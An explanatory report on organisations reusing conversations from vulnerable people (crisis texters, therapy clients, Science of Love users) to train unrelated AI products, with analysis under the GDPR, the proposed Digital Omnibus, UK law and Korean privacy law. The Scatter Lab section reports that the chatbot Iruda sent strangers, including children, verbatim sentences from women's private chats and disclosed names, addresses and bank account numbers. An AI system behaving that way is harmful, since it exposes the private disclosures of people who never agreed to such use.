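# Reusing conversations from vulnerable users to train unrelated AI products

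## How a private conversation becomes training data

Crisis lines, therapy apps, companion chatbots, children's toys and care robots keep records of what people say to them. Some of the organisations behind these services have used the records to train artificial intelligence (AI) products that the speakers never asked for, or have let another company do so. For example, people texted Crisis Text Line, a free American service staffed by volunteers, about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or trouble at home. The company Loris.ai later used anonymised data from those conversations to develop software that helps customer-service agents gauge the mood of a chat, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

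Interaction data is the record of what a person said, typed or did while using a service, with details such as the time, the device and any risk flag. Secondary use is any use of data for a purpose other than the one for which the service collected it. This includes many practices, some of them hard to object to, such as a helpline using old conversations to teach new volunteers.

### From log to model

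People who contact Crisis Text Line get a link to its privacy policy at the start of every conversation and must accept the policy to use the service, as its chief executive, Trujillo (2025), explained in *Response From Crisis Text Line*. At this stage, they can prevent any reuse only by going without the help. The resulting record includes transcripts, timestamps, area codes and the surveys in which counsellors note what issues came up and where they referred the person, according to Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues (2019) in *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships*. The transcripts also contain counsellors' own words, as Reierson (2024), a former volunteer writing on his own behalf, pointed out in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*.

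A text service cannot run without storing conversations. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, boyd (2022), a founding member of the helpline's board, described how counsellors hand conversations over to one another and texters pick them up again hours or days later. At this point, only the helpline holds the record. Its board decides how long to keep it, and gave texters a codeword, currently DELETE, that triggers deletion. Counsellors learned to give the codeword to anyone who asked. The terms of service also mentioned it, though boyd did not expect anyone in crisis to find it there.

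The operator usually removes names before outsiders see a record. Before sharing data with academic researchers, Crisis Text Line removed names, addresses, email addresses and social media handles, and blurred riskier details such as the name of a university. Pisani and colleagues warned that very few facts can identify a person and that combining datasets makes this easier, so the helpline also bound researchers by contract not to re-identify anyone. But once an operator has unlinked a transcript from a phone number, it may be unable to find that transcript when the texter asks for its deletion. In that case, only the operator and any committee it chooses to consult can stop the reuse.

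Many kinds of training then need labels, judgements such as "high risk" or "poor reply" attached to each text. In crisis work the label often exists already, because a trained operator assessed the caller's risk during the call. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) relies on such labels. Other companies pay people to read the conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that humans were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. The readers are hundreds of contractors who rate the chatbot's replies. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they see no usernames but can see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user, which sometimes hints at where that person lives. OpenAI says a filter removes personal information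 first, but concedes that it can miss uncommon identifiers. Contractors like these have no authority over how the text is used and can at most refuse the work or tell somebody about it.

Training means adjusting the numerical settings inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. For specialised material, developers often take a model already trained on general text and train it further on a smaller set, which they call fine-tuning. An invented message, "I've told three people and nobody listens", might come from a suicidal teenager or from a man with a broken boiler. A model that links this wording to rising distress is useful in both conversations, which is why crisis transcripts could interest a call centre. Reierson recorded that Loris promoted the helpline's data as "sentiment-rich".

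Whoever trains a model needs access to the data, but the operator keeps a good deal of control if it grants access without handing over copies. In Crisis Text Line's academic pilot, for example, researchers analysed the transcripts on a virtual machine that the helpline provided, with copying and exporting switched off. Each team received only the variables it needed, for up to a year. The helpline's board modelled its agreement with Loris on its arrangements for researchers.

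In the last step, a developer releases the model, sells a product built on it or licenses it to others. The model may have memorised some of its examples, yet its new holders may never see a transcript. A texter who objects must now reach a company they never dealt with, and the parties to the licence, a regulator or a court are best placed to act on the objection. When Crisis Text Line ended its arrangement with Loris in January 2022, it asked Loris to delete the data and said that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. Its announcement, *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, does not mention software that Loris had already built.

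### How far the new use lies from the old

A product is unrelated if it does not serve the person, or the need, for which the data was given. Some uses are more closely related than others, and the closest is when an operator improves the same service. Nancy Lublin, who co-founded Crisis Text Line, said in a 2015 talk that the words "numbs" and "sleeve" together almost certainly indicated self-cutting, so software could suggest a question for the counsellor to ask. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) gives this as an example of the helpline's internal use of its data. When texters outnumber counsellors, the helpline also analyses opening messages to reach those in most physical danger first.

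A use further from the original purpose is to build a new product for the same kind of user. A therapy app might, for instance, use its clients' messages to train a chatbot for other people who want therapy. The chatbot serves the same need, but a client who confided in a human therapist may dislike having helped to build a substitute for one. Crisis Text Line's board faced a version of this problem within its own service when it was asked whether software should take over some conversations. It refused, but continued to let software assist the counsellors.

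The process ends with a product for someone other than the original users, such as the customer-service software. Businesses buy that software to calm customers who complain.

Whether a new use of conversations seems related to the original service depends largely on how broadly its purpose is described. The Loris proposal grew out of a plan to teach crisis skills to people outside the helpline, and boyd voted for it hoping that if more people had those skills, fewer would need a crisis line. The product looks closely related to the helpline when described that way, but not when described as customer service software. A purpose as broad as "helping people under stress" would cover nearly anything, which is one reason European law has a formal test of whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one.

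Critics of the Loris arrangement mostly objected to the commercial use of the data. The privacy researcher Jennifer King, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, accepted using the data to help other people but thought that a nonprofit crossed an ethical line by commercialising it. EPIC, an American privacy group, had supported academic research on scrubbed transcripts but objected to commercial use however thoroughly the transcripts were processed. Whether a use is commercial is a separate question from whether it helps people in crisis, since a company could sell helplines a better detector of suicide risk and a university could run a study that did nothing for texters. Reviewers for Crisis Text Line's academic pilot asked what a project would do for texters and the crisis field, and they rejected projects aimed at for-profit ventures. They accepted 20 of more than 100 applications, including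 work on the language of abused young people who seek help and an attempt to correlate the weather with demand for the service.

### Vulnerability as a situation

A vulnerable user here is a person whose age, illness, distress, dependence or confinement makes it harder to understand, refuse or contest a use of their data. Research rules often define vulnerability by group and give children in particular extra protection, but this covers only part of the problem. These conditions can last for years or for one night, and an adult with a steady job and no diagnosis can be as exposed during a crisis as a child with a talking toy. Someone who lives alone may depend on a care robot for most of the day's conversation, and a prisoner may be allowed to call only one line.

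Vulnerable users can find it hard to refuse a data policy, because the service may be the only help they can get. About two-thirds of the texters who answered Crisis Text Line's optional survey had no access to professional mental health support. People also misjudge how their chats are protected. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Participants wrongly believed that the health privacy rules that bind a licensed therapist also covered their chats, and they took the software's warm tone as a sign that somebody was accountable. They also valued emotional disclosures less than financial or location data, an attitude the researchers named "intangible vulnerability". Twenty-one interviews cannot show how common these beliefs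 are, but recruitment favoured younger and more technically confident people, so the wider public may well know less.

Objecting later is even harder. A person must learn that the reuse happened, show which record is theirs, and be willing to revisit the crisis to argue about it. The operator can't easily ask permission later either. For example, emergency responders do not always tell Crisis Text Line whether a texter survived.

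Research ethics has two standard safeguards for people in this position, consent and ethics review. Consent means that a person agrees freely after learning, in terms they can follow, what will happen. Ethics review means that a committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve research on people before it starts. Both safeguards have gaps for interaction data. A member of the helpline's own board wrote that "A ToS is not consent", referring to terms of service. Eysenbach, who edited the journal in which Pisani and colleagues published, agreed that a link to such terms is not necessarily informed consent. He also pointed out that review boards routinely waive consent for de-identified data, and that many companies have no review board. A helpline can therefore pass a conversation to a software firm without either safeguard applying.

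### The case for reuse

The argument for reusing these conversations begins with the scarcity of suitable data. Most computational research on suicide risk relies on social media posts or clinical notes, which differ from live conversations with someone trying to help. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* describes the first classifier its authors know of for crisis calls in Levantine Arabic. Another helpline, Sahar, answers in Hebrew and Arabic, but its published analysis covered only the Hebrew chats. Without records of real calls, developers of tools for Arabic speakers would have to rely on data from other languages or wait. An earlier study of text-based counselling suggests the effort can be worthwhile, since a neural model missed fewer at-risk clients than a simpler one based on word frequencies. The Arabic results were less settled, as performance varied substantially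 with the underlying model and the definition of risk.

Crisis Text Line's leaders made a moral argument as well. In boyd's view it would have been unethical *not* to use past conversations to train counsellors, even without texters' explicit consent, because the next person in crisis would get worse help. Trujillo argues that the data also serve public health. During the first Covid-19 lockdowns in March 2020, the helpline recorded a surge in conversations but a fall in suicidal ideation, a pattern that a slower survey might have missed.

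Simulated data can reduce the need for real conversations, but it is unlikely to eliminate that need soon. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), funded by the health technology company Verily, tested a crisis detector on simulated messages, so it put nobody's disclosures at risk. Half of those messages had 12 words or fewer. Crisis Text Line's conversations average about 30 messages each (nearly 300 million messages in nearly 10 million conversations), and danger may emerge only gradually over an exchange of that length.

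All of this supports reuse that benefits people in crisis. It gives much weaker support to the customer-service product, which needs a different justification, such as income for the helpline or a general increase in empathy.

### Three questions for each case

Cases that differ in country, technology and law can be compared by asking what people were told, how different the new use was from the original one, and who could check how the conversations were used.

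Whether users knew that their conversations could become training data depends on what they could see and understand at the time. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reported that many AI companies say they train on users' conversations. A policy that permits training does not prove that a particular conversation was used to train a particular model. Operators also can't assume that users will ask where their words go next. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,514 Reddit posts about the risks of medical AI. About 13% concerned how models are trained or validated, and fewer than 1% concerned sharing with third parties.

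Judging how far a new use is from the original one requires comparing the two products and the people they serve, however the operator describes its purpose. Outside oversight depends on whether anyone beyond the project knew enough to stop it and had the power to do so. Crisis Text Line had an ethics committee of outside experts, which reviewed every academic proposal that passed the staff's first screening. According to Eysenbach, the members who wrote about that work were apparently never consulted about Loris.

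## What European purpose limitation law allows

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, sets out the principle of purpose limitation. An organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then process the data in a way incompatible with those purposes. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) explain that the GDPR does permit a change of purpose under narrow conditions.

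An organisation can ask people to consent to the new purpose or rely on a law that authorises the change. If it has neither, it must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), which covers the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned and any safeguards. A use that passes needs no legal basis beyond the one that covered the original collection. Article 6 lists six such bases, including consent, a contract with the person, and the organisation's "legitimate interests" if the person's own interests do not override them.

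### How close the link must be

The leading case on the test involved Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a server failed in April 2018, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" told Digi that he had accessed data on about 322,000 people. The Hungarian data protection authority fined the company 100 million forints (about €248,000). Digi challenged the decision in a Budapest court, which asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the GDPR.

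In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU held that copying data into a new database is further processing, even inside the same company. The Court read the five factors as reflecting the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the new use, which must also respect customers' legitimate expectations. Digi's tests had such a link because errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service that customers had signed up for. Nothing in the file suggested that the data were sensitive or that the tests themselves had harmed anyone, but the Court left the Budapest court to check. Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests required, and its excuse that it had overlooked the database was irrelevant.

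Digi's new use involved the same company, the same customers and a fault in the same service, so the ruling gives little guidance on uses less closely linked to the original purpose. Lawyers also differ on how the factors combine. The law firm Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* suggests that meeting even one of them may be enough. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* describes an assessment of all the circumstances, and notes that the Court repeated its close-link wording in a 2023 case. Helbing's reading fits the judgment better. If one factor were enough, a company could justify almost any reuse by encrypting the data.

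### One therapy app, three products

Suppose a European therapy app connects clients with human therapists, and its operator tells clients that it will use their messages to provide therapy. The operator later wants to train three products on those messages: an alert that warns the app's therapists when a client may be at risk, a wellbeing chatbot for the public, and a sales assistant for another company.

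The *link between purposes* is close for the alert. A therapist who misses a suicidal message fails to provide the service the client signed up for, much as database errors threatened Digi's broadband service. The chatbot addresses a similar need but serves other people, so the app would have to argue that therapy and general wellbeing are closely enough related. The sales assistant shares only a technique with therapy, reading emotion in text.

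*Context* includes the relationship between the person and the organisation, and what the person could reasonably expect from it. Clients write to a therapist in confidence, often when they badly need a reply. Most would expect somebody to watch for signs of danger, but few would expect their messages to help build a chatbot, and hardly any would expect them to help build a sales tool. Article 6(4) does not mention vulnerability, but context is the natural factor under which to consider it.

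The *nature of the data* is the same in all three cases and counts against each. Messages about depression or abuse are far more sensitive than subscriber records, so a link that was close enough for a broadband database may not be close enough here.

The alert has the most direct *consequences* for clients, even though it is closest to the original purpose. It could save someone's life, but a false alarm could send the police to someone's home. The app can reduce that danger by having a therapist check every alert. With the other two products, clients mainly risk having a model reveal something they wrote. They may also stop confiding in their therapist once they hear about the reuse. A seller could also use a model trained on distressed people's conversations to detect when a customer is easiest to persuade.

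*Safeguards* can include encryption or pseudonymisation, which means replacing people's names with codes that can be traced back to them. The app could pseudonymise the messages before training any of the three products, keep them on its own servers and delete the training copy afterwards. These promises become harder to enforce once another company has the messages. Good safeguards can decide a close case by lowering the risk, but they do not make the two purposes more similar.

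The alert would therefore probably pass, and the sales assistant would almost certainly fail. The chatbot is arguable, though the sensitivity of the messages and the clients' expectations are both reasons to ask them first. The app could not justify either product by rewriting its privacy policy afterwards, because an organisation must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data.

### Health data and consent

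Even if the reuse passed the compatibility test, the therapy app's operator would still need a separate exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, which otherwise prohibits processing health data and other sensitive categories such as religion and sexual orientation. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. The operator could plausibly defend the alert as part of providing health care. For the chatbot and the sales assistant, it would in practice need explicit consent, unless the chatbot qualified as research that a law authorises.

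Article 9 also applies to services that employ no clinicians. In its 2024 *Lindenapotheke* ruling, the Court of Justice held that the details customers enter when ordering non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data. A companion chatbot's log that mentions antidepressants or panic attacks very likely contains health data too.

It is less clear whether an organisation can use the compatibility test for data it collected by consent. PANELFIT, a project that wrote guidelines on data protection in research, says it cannot, except for a few purposes the GDPR approves in advance. Consent is always given for specified purposes, and PANELFIT considers it unfair and opaque to widen them later. Article 6(4) leaves room for the opposite view, since it exempts new uses that rest on consent from the test but does not exclude data first collected by consent. PANELFIT has the better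 argument for vulnerable users, because otherwise a company could extend a person's agreement to something they never considered. But an app that relied on a contract from the start would not face this objection, so a user's protection may depend on which legal basis the company chose.

### When commercial training counts as research

Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific research is presumed compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply safeguards, such as using no more data than they need. The GDPR's preamble defines research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. A company could therefore claim that training a commercial model is research and avoid assessing the five factors. Scatter Lab, a Korean chatbot company, raised a similar defence under Korean law.

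*What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), written on behalf of researchers, universities and libraries, says that no EU law defines research in its operative provisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Research would include technological development and could apply existing knowledge in new ways. It would have to aim to contribute to society's knowledge and wellbeing and follow ethical standards, but it could also serve a commercial interest. According to *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, by the law firm William Fry, the proposal also confirms that reusing data for research is automatically compatible with the purpose for which it was collected.

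The European Parliament's two lead members on the proposal disagree about this definition. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, bases hers on the OECD's template for research and development. Marina Kaljurand, of the Socialists and Democrats, would remove the sentence about commercial interests and limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. Other members want the law to state that developing and training AI can be research, while some on the far left and far right want the definition to exclude both.

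Axel Voss, another member, argues that work should count as research based on its purpose, method and contribution to knowledge, regardless of who does it. That would be fair to a company laboratory that studies suicide risk and publishes its findings. But a company could relabel ordinary product development as research, and the people whose messages it used would have no easy way to tell the difference. Some members would delete the definition because it could lead to lighter duties. Wyber replies that regulators and courts would then have to decide what counts as research case by case, as they do now.

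The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, initially dropped the definition. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed that in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's presidency later proposed a definition based on principles such as independence, a contribution to the public interest and the development of scientific knowledge. In November 2026, Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, from a group of research organisations, praised the Council's progress but asked for a definition based on the activity and its methods rather than its expected contribution to innovation.

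A sales assistant built in secret would be unlikely to qualify under any of these definitions, including the Commission's, because its purpose is not to add to society's knowledge. The wording matters more for a product like the wellbeing chatbot, if its developer also publishes a study of how well it works.

### Coded messages and trained models

These rules cover only personal data, so a company may argue that coded transcripts, or a model trained on them, fall outside the law. The Court of Justice dealt with coded data in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Spain's Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The Board's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte, and some commenters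 complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies.

The Court held that opinions are closely linked to the people who express them, so the comments were personal data for the Board. But coded data are personal for a given holder only if that holder has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. The Board still had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

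If a therapy app pseudonymises its messages and gives them to a software firm, the GDPR may therefore not apply to the firm, but it still applies to the app. The app's purpose for sharing the messages must be compatible with the one it collected them for, and it must tell clients who will receive their words. The GDPR could still apply to the firm if the transcripts contain enough detail to identify their authors, and a few details may be enough.

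In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators cooperate, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The EDPB also accepted that legitimate interests can justify training in some cases. The developer must have a lawful interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the rights and reasonable expectations of the people concerned.

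The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. A company that deploys somebody else's model should make an appropriate check of how the developer built it. But if the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach does not make its later use unlawful. A company that misused conversations in training could therefore still operate the resulting model lawfully, although regulators can punish the training itself and, in some cases, order the company to erase the model. The EDPB left health data and the compatibility test out of its analysis, so the opinion does not settle whether the therapy app could build any of its three products.

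### The Digital Omnibus and AI training

The Commission also wants to make it easier to train AI on personal data. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the proposed Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, and a new exception in Article 9 would cover some sensitive data.

The Council of the EU changed its position on Article 88c during 2026. The EDPB and the EDPS had supported the idea in February on condition that the law included safeguards, but the member states opposed it in April, as Agence Europe (2026) reported. By September the Council's draft mentioned legitimate interests only in a recital, an explanatory paragraph in the preamble. Companies objected in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital would not give them certainty and that countries might interpret it differently. On 21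 October the Council announced an agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026), which restored the article as Article 88 bis.

None of this was law in December 2026. Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that any line could still change. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, though Germany's reported objections were mainly about trade secrets and cookies.

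Supporters of Article 88 bis can argue that it mostly clarifies the law. Many developers already rely on legitimate interests, though lawyers dispute whether the law allows this. In Cornelißen's reading, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who would keep a right to object. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who defended the deal, said it maintained "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights".

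The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the same text a "digital expropriation". It argues that the law would presume that a company's interest prevails, even for chats people typed decades ago and for people who were never customers of an AI company. It also says the safeguards only repeat existing duties. The two sides disagree about whether the weighing of interests would still have any force, and a court would probably have to decide. Even on noyb's reading, a legal basis for training does not by itself make the purpose compatible. A therapy app would still have to explain how training a sales assistant is compatible with providing therapy, unless a court treated Article 88 bis as a law that authorises the change.

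The exception for sensitive data could matter more to vulnerable users. It would cover residual health data that end up in a training set incidentally, but not data that a company collects deliberately. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A therapy app could hardly use this exception, because it collects health disclosures deliberately. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot might argue that such disclosures are a small and unintended part of its logs. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed people who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support, so the exception might cover the most private things those people typed.

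The Council would leave the definition of personal data unchanged but add Article 25a on pseudonymised data, which largely follows *EDPS v SRB*. Pseudonymised data would not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it, but would become personal again if the recipient passed it to someone who can. This would give organisations a clearer rule for sharing data, and people some protection if recipients really cannot identify them. The weakness is that the recipient would make the first judgement about whether it can identify people.

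### Britain's reform and the Foresight dispute

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has already amended its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 8A to the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). The article keeps the five factors but lists some uses that count as compatible without weighing them, including scientific research, responses to emergencies and the protection of vulnerable people. The Act defines scientific research as any research that can "reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial.

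Under Article 8A, an organisation that relied on consent to collect data must normally ask for consent again before using the data for a new purpose, and research is not one of the exceptions. This is stricter than the broad research rule suggests, but it does not protect someone whose app relied on a contract rather than consent.

The new list helps in an emergency, when a service should not have to work through five factors before sharing information about a person in danger. The broad definition of research gives companies the same certainty as universities. But ministers can add uses to the list by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament. A company might also describe commercial model training as scientific research and so avoid assessing how closely the training relates to the original service.

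A dispute over health records in England shows that people can disagree about reusing data even when the original and new purposes both concern health. Researchers trained Foresight, an AI model, inside a secure NHS system on the medical records of about 57 million people, with identifying details removed. The model predicts what is likely to happen next in a patient's medical history, such as a diagnosis or a hospital admission. Some of the training data came from general practitioners' records that NHS England had gathered for pandemic planning and research.

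In 2025 the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners complained that nobody had consulted them about the project. They questioned whether it was lawful to train a model with such wide abilities on records gathered for work on Covid-19. NHS England paused the project that June.

The project had a reasonable defence. The model stayed under NHS control, and the researchers were working within a programme on Covid-19. They needed wide-ranging records to study the disease's effects on heart disease and other conditions, so the two purposes were much more closely linked than therapy and sales. The doctors objected that a model able to predict almost any illness is not a Covid-19 model just because its first study concerns Covid-19. They had released the records in an emergency, for a stated purpose, and had to answer to patients who trusted them with the information.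 The doctors' professional bodies could raise the complaint with NHS England, but most of the 57 million patients probably did not know that the model existed.

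## Scatter Lab: messages from a relationship app and a chatbot

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, built a chatbot for the general public from conversations that people had submitted for relationship advice, whereas the Foresight researchers used medical records for medical research. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, fined the company in 2021, and a court awarded damages to users in 2025. The company has appealed the judgment, but the reuse itself is well established.

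### Two apps and a chatbot

Scatter Lab's apps, Text At and Science of Love, analysed conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. Science of Love users submitted chats with a boyfriend, for example, and got advice about the relationship. Kim reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that the app had 2.3 million downloads in Korea. The company had promoted the app as a source of 10 billion KakaoTalk conversations for its AI technology, but users did not know that their messages were going into new products.

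From February 2020 to January 2021, Scatter Lab used the messages to develop and run Iruda, also known as Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* describes two ways the company used them. It trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users, an average of nearly 16,000 each, so many people had probably submitted months or years of chat. It also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database. When somebody wrote to Iruda, the software replied with a message chosen from that database.

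The reply bank was a more direct intrusion than model training because it sent real women's words to strangers by design, whereas a trained model may or may not reproduce its training data. Removing names does not always disguise a message. If a woman had once asked her boyfriend "Did the bakery ever give you your deposit back?" (an invented example), either of them might recognise the line.

Iruda launched on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks. Scatter Lab suspended it in January after complaints about its offensive remarks on sexual minorities. By then there was also a scandal over the origin of its data, which, according to Kim, came to light because Iruda's answers had begun to include app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers.

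### What the company promised to delete

Scatter Lab apologised on 13 January 2021 for managing data carelessly, but did not concede that it had lacked consent. It maintained that there was "no legal issue" with how it had collected the conversations, as Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*. Two days later, it promised to discard Iruda's database and model once the official investigations ended.

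The promise did not cover all the original chats. Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab would delete those only for users who asked, so it could keep the conversations of anyone who missed the news or did nothing. The company also argued that the database held only separate, de-identified sentences, and that the model could not leak personal information because it stored numerical vectors. However, storing text as numbers does not rule out memorisation, and the argument about vectors did not apply to the reply bank, because Iruda had to be able to send its sentences verbatim.

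Users who wanted their messages destroyed also needed some record of them to prove what Scatter Lab had done, so immediate deletion would have created a different problem. Around 400 people sued the company that January, and their side asked the Seoul Eastern District Court to preserve the evidence, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

### Why "new service development" was not consent

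The Commission announced its decision on 28 April 2021, after investigating for about 100 days. The main dispute was over the two apps' privacy policies, which listed "new service development" among the purposes for collecting data. Park (2021) explained in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* that Scatter Lab treated anyone who logged in as having agreed to this.

The Commission held that users had not consented to the use of their messages for Iruda by logging in under such a policy. Someone seeking dating advice could not have guessed from those three words that a chatbot would learn from their messages, let alone that it might reveal them to other people. The phrase also left users with little control over their information and exposed them to harm they could not foresee. The Commission therefore concluded that the company had used the messages beyond the purpose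 it collected them for.

Park, a partner in a Korean law firm, says companies describe their purpose vaguely in such clauses partly because they often do not yet know what they will build when they collect the data, and they find it hard to go back to users for permission later. This is a real difficulty for developers, but if Scatter Lab could not describe the future product, its users could hardly have agreed to it.

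The answer was less obvious in 2021 than it may look now. The Commission's chair, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts it consulted had disagreed. An activist at the Korean Progressive Network, a data rights group, told Kim that the technology firms then under criticism did not seem to have mishandled data on purpose. The activist blamed missing rules and guidelines, and the companies' lack of awareness.

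### Eight violations

The Commission found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act, which Jo set out in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Five concerned Text At and Science of Love:

- collecting the data of children under 14 without a guardian's consent;
- processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent;
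- failing to destroy the data of members who had left;
- failing to destroy, or store separately, the data of members inactive for more than a year;
- failing to inform people clearly and obtain their consent.

Two more violations concerned the chatbot Iruda. Scatter Lab again collected children's data without a guardian's consent, and it used KakaoTalk messages beyond their original purpose. The eighth violation was a disclosure on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

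The violations involving former and inactive members show that leaving the app gave users little control over their conversations. Scatter Lab could still hold a person's conversation with a partner after the person had ended the relationship, deleted the app and forgotten about it.

The company had to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, for these violations. The total consisted of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won administrative fine, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). The Commission also issued corrective orders. Scatter Lab said it felt "a heavy sense of social responsibility", promised to comply and began work on keeping children under 14 off its services.

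Until then, Scatter Lab had set no age limit. The Commission counted 48,000 children under 14 whose data the company had collected through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love and 39,000 through Iruda. These figures add up to 207,000, though a child who used two of the services may be counted twice. They do not show how many children's messages went into the training data. The chatbot also answered children who talked to Iruda with sentences from adult women's private chats.

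### The sentences on GitHub

Scatter Lab posted AI models on GitHub from October 2019 to January 2021, along with 1,431 sentences from KakaoTalk conversations. The company itself counted slightly more, about 1,700 sentences from 100 stretches of conversation. The 1,431 sentences included 22 names without surnames and 34 place names, which Park describes as being at the district or neighbourhood level. They also showed people's gender and whether the speakers were friends or lovers. A mutual friend might recognise a couple from just a first name, a neighbourhood and a dozen lines of conversation.

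Korean law forbids organisations that share pseudonymised data from including information that could identify a particular person. Scatter Lab said its software had removed real names automatically but had missed some. This undermined its wider claim to have de-identified people's messages, because the filter had failed on a small sample that the company itself had put online. If the filter had missed names at the same rate in the reply bank, the bank's 100 million sentences would have contained about 1.5 million names. The sample may not have been typical, but Iruda's answers suggest that the filtering of the reply bank was incomplete too. The Commission found that Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the 9.4 billion training messages.

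Park argues that finding every personal detail in free text is nearly impossible, and would excuse companies that miss some without intent or gross negligence. This would be fair to a developer whose filter misses an unusual nickname. The argument is much less persuasive for phone numbers, which follow a fixed pattern that simple software can find.

The files were public for 15 months, mostly before Iruda existed. The app's users had no reason to look for their conversations on a site for programmers.

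### The other person in the chat

Often only one participant in a KakaoTalk conversation had installed the app, and Kim reported that Scatter Lab did not get consent from the others. The figure of 600,000 includes only the app's users, so the number of people whose words helped build Iruda was probably much larger.

The partners had not seen even a vague privacy policy and had received no advice in return for their messages. Scatter Lab offered to delete conversations when users asked, but a former boyfriend could not object until he discovered that somebody had submitted his messages. Better wording in the policy could have fixed the problem with the users' consent but not with their partners', since one person cannot consent on another's behalf. None of the eight violations Jo lists specifically concerns partners.

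The original analysis is defensible. People have long shown friends puzzling messages from someone they are dating, and an app can't give useful advice from only half of an exchange. But a friend does not usually keep the message and repeat it to strangers. The need for advice might excuse sharing a partner's words with an app, but it does not excuse putting them into a public chatbot.

Training only on the messages of the person who agreed would help only partly, because people repeat and respond to what others tell them. If a user wrote "I'm sorry your test came back positive" (another invented example), the health information would be about the partner.

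### The 2025 judgment

The users' lawsuit took more than four years. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain clear and meaningful consent. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court's Civil Division)*, the court rejected the company's arguments that the data were sufficiently pseudonymised and that the training was scientific research, which would have exempted it from needing consent.

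These defences had some basis in Korean law. Amendments to the data laws had introduced special rules for pseudonymised data, and Park reads these rules as allowing companies to use such data to develop new services. Like the European presumption in favour of research, the rules let a company reuse data without asking each person again. But they apply only to data that the company has pseudonymised, and Scatter Lab's handling of names and phone numbers made it hard to show that it had done so.

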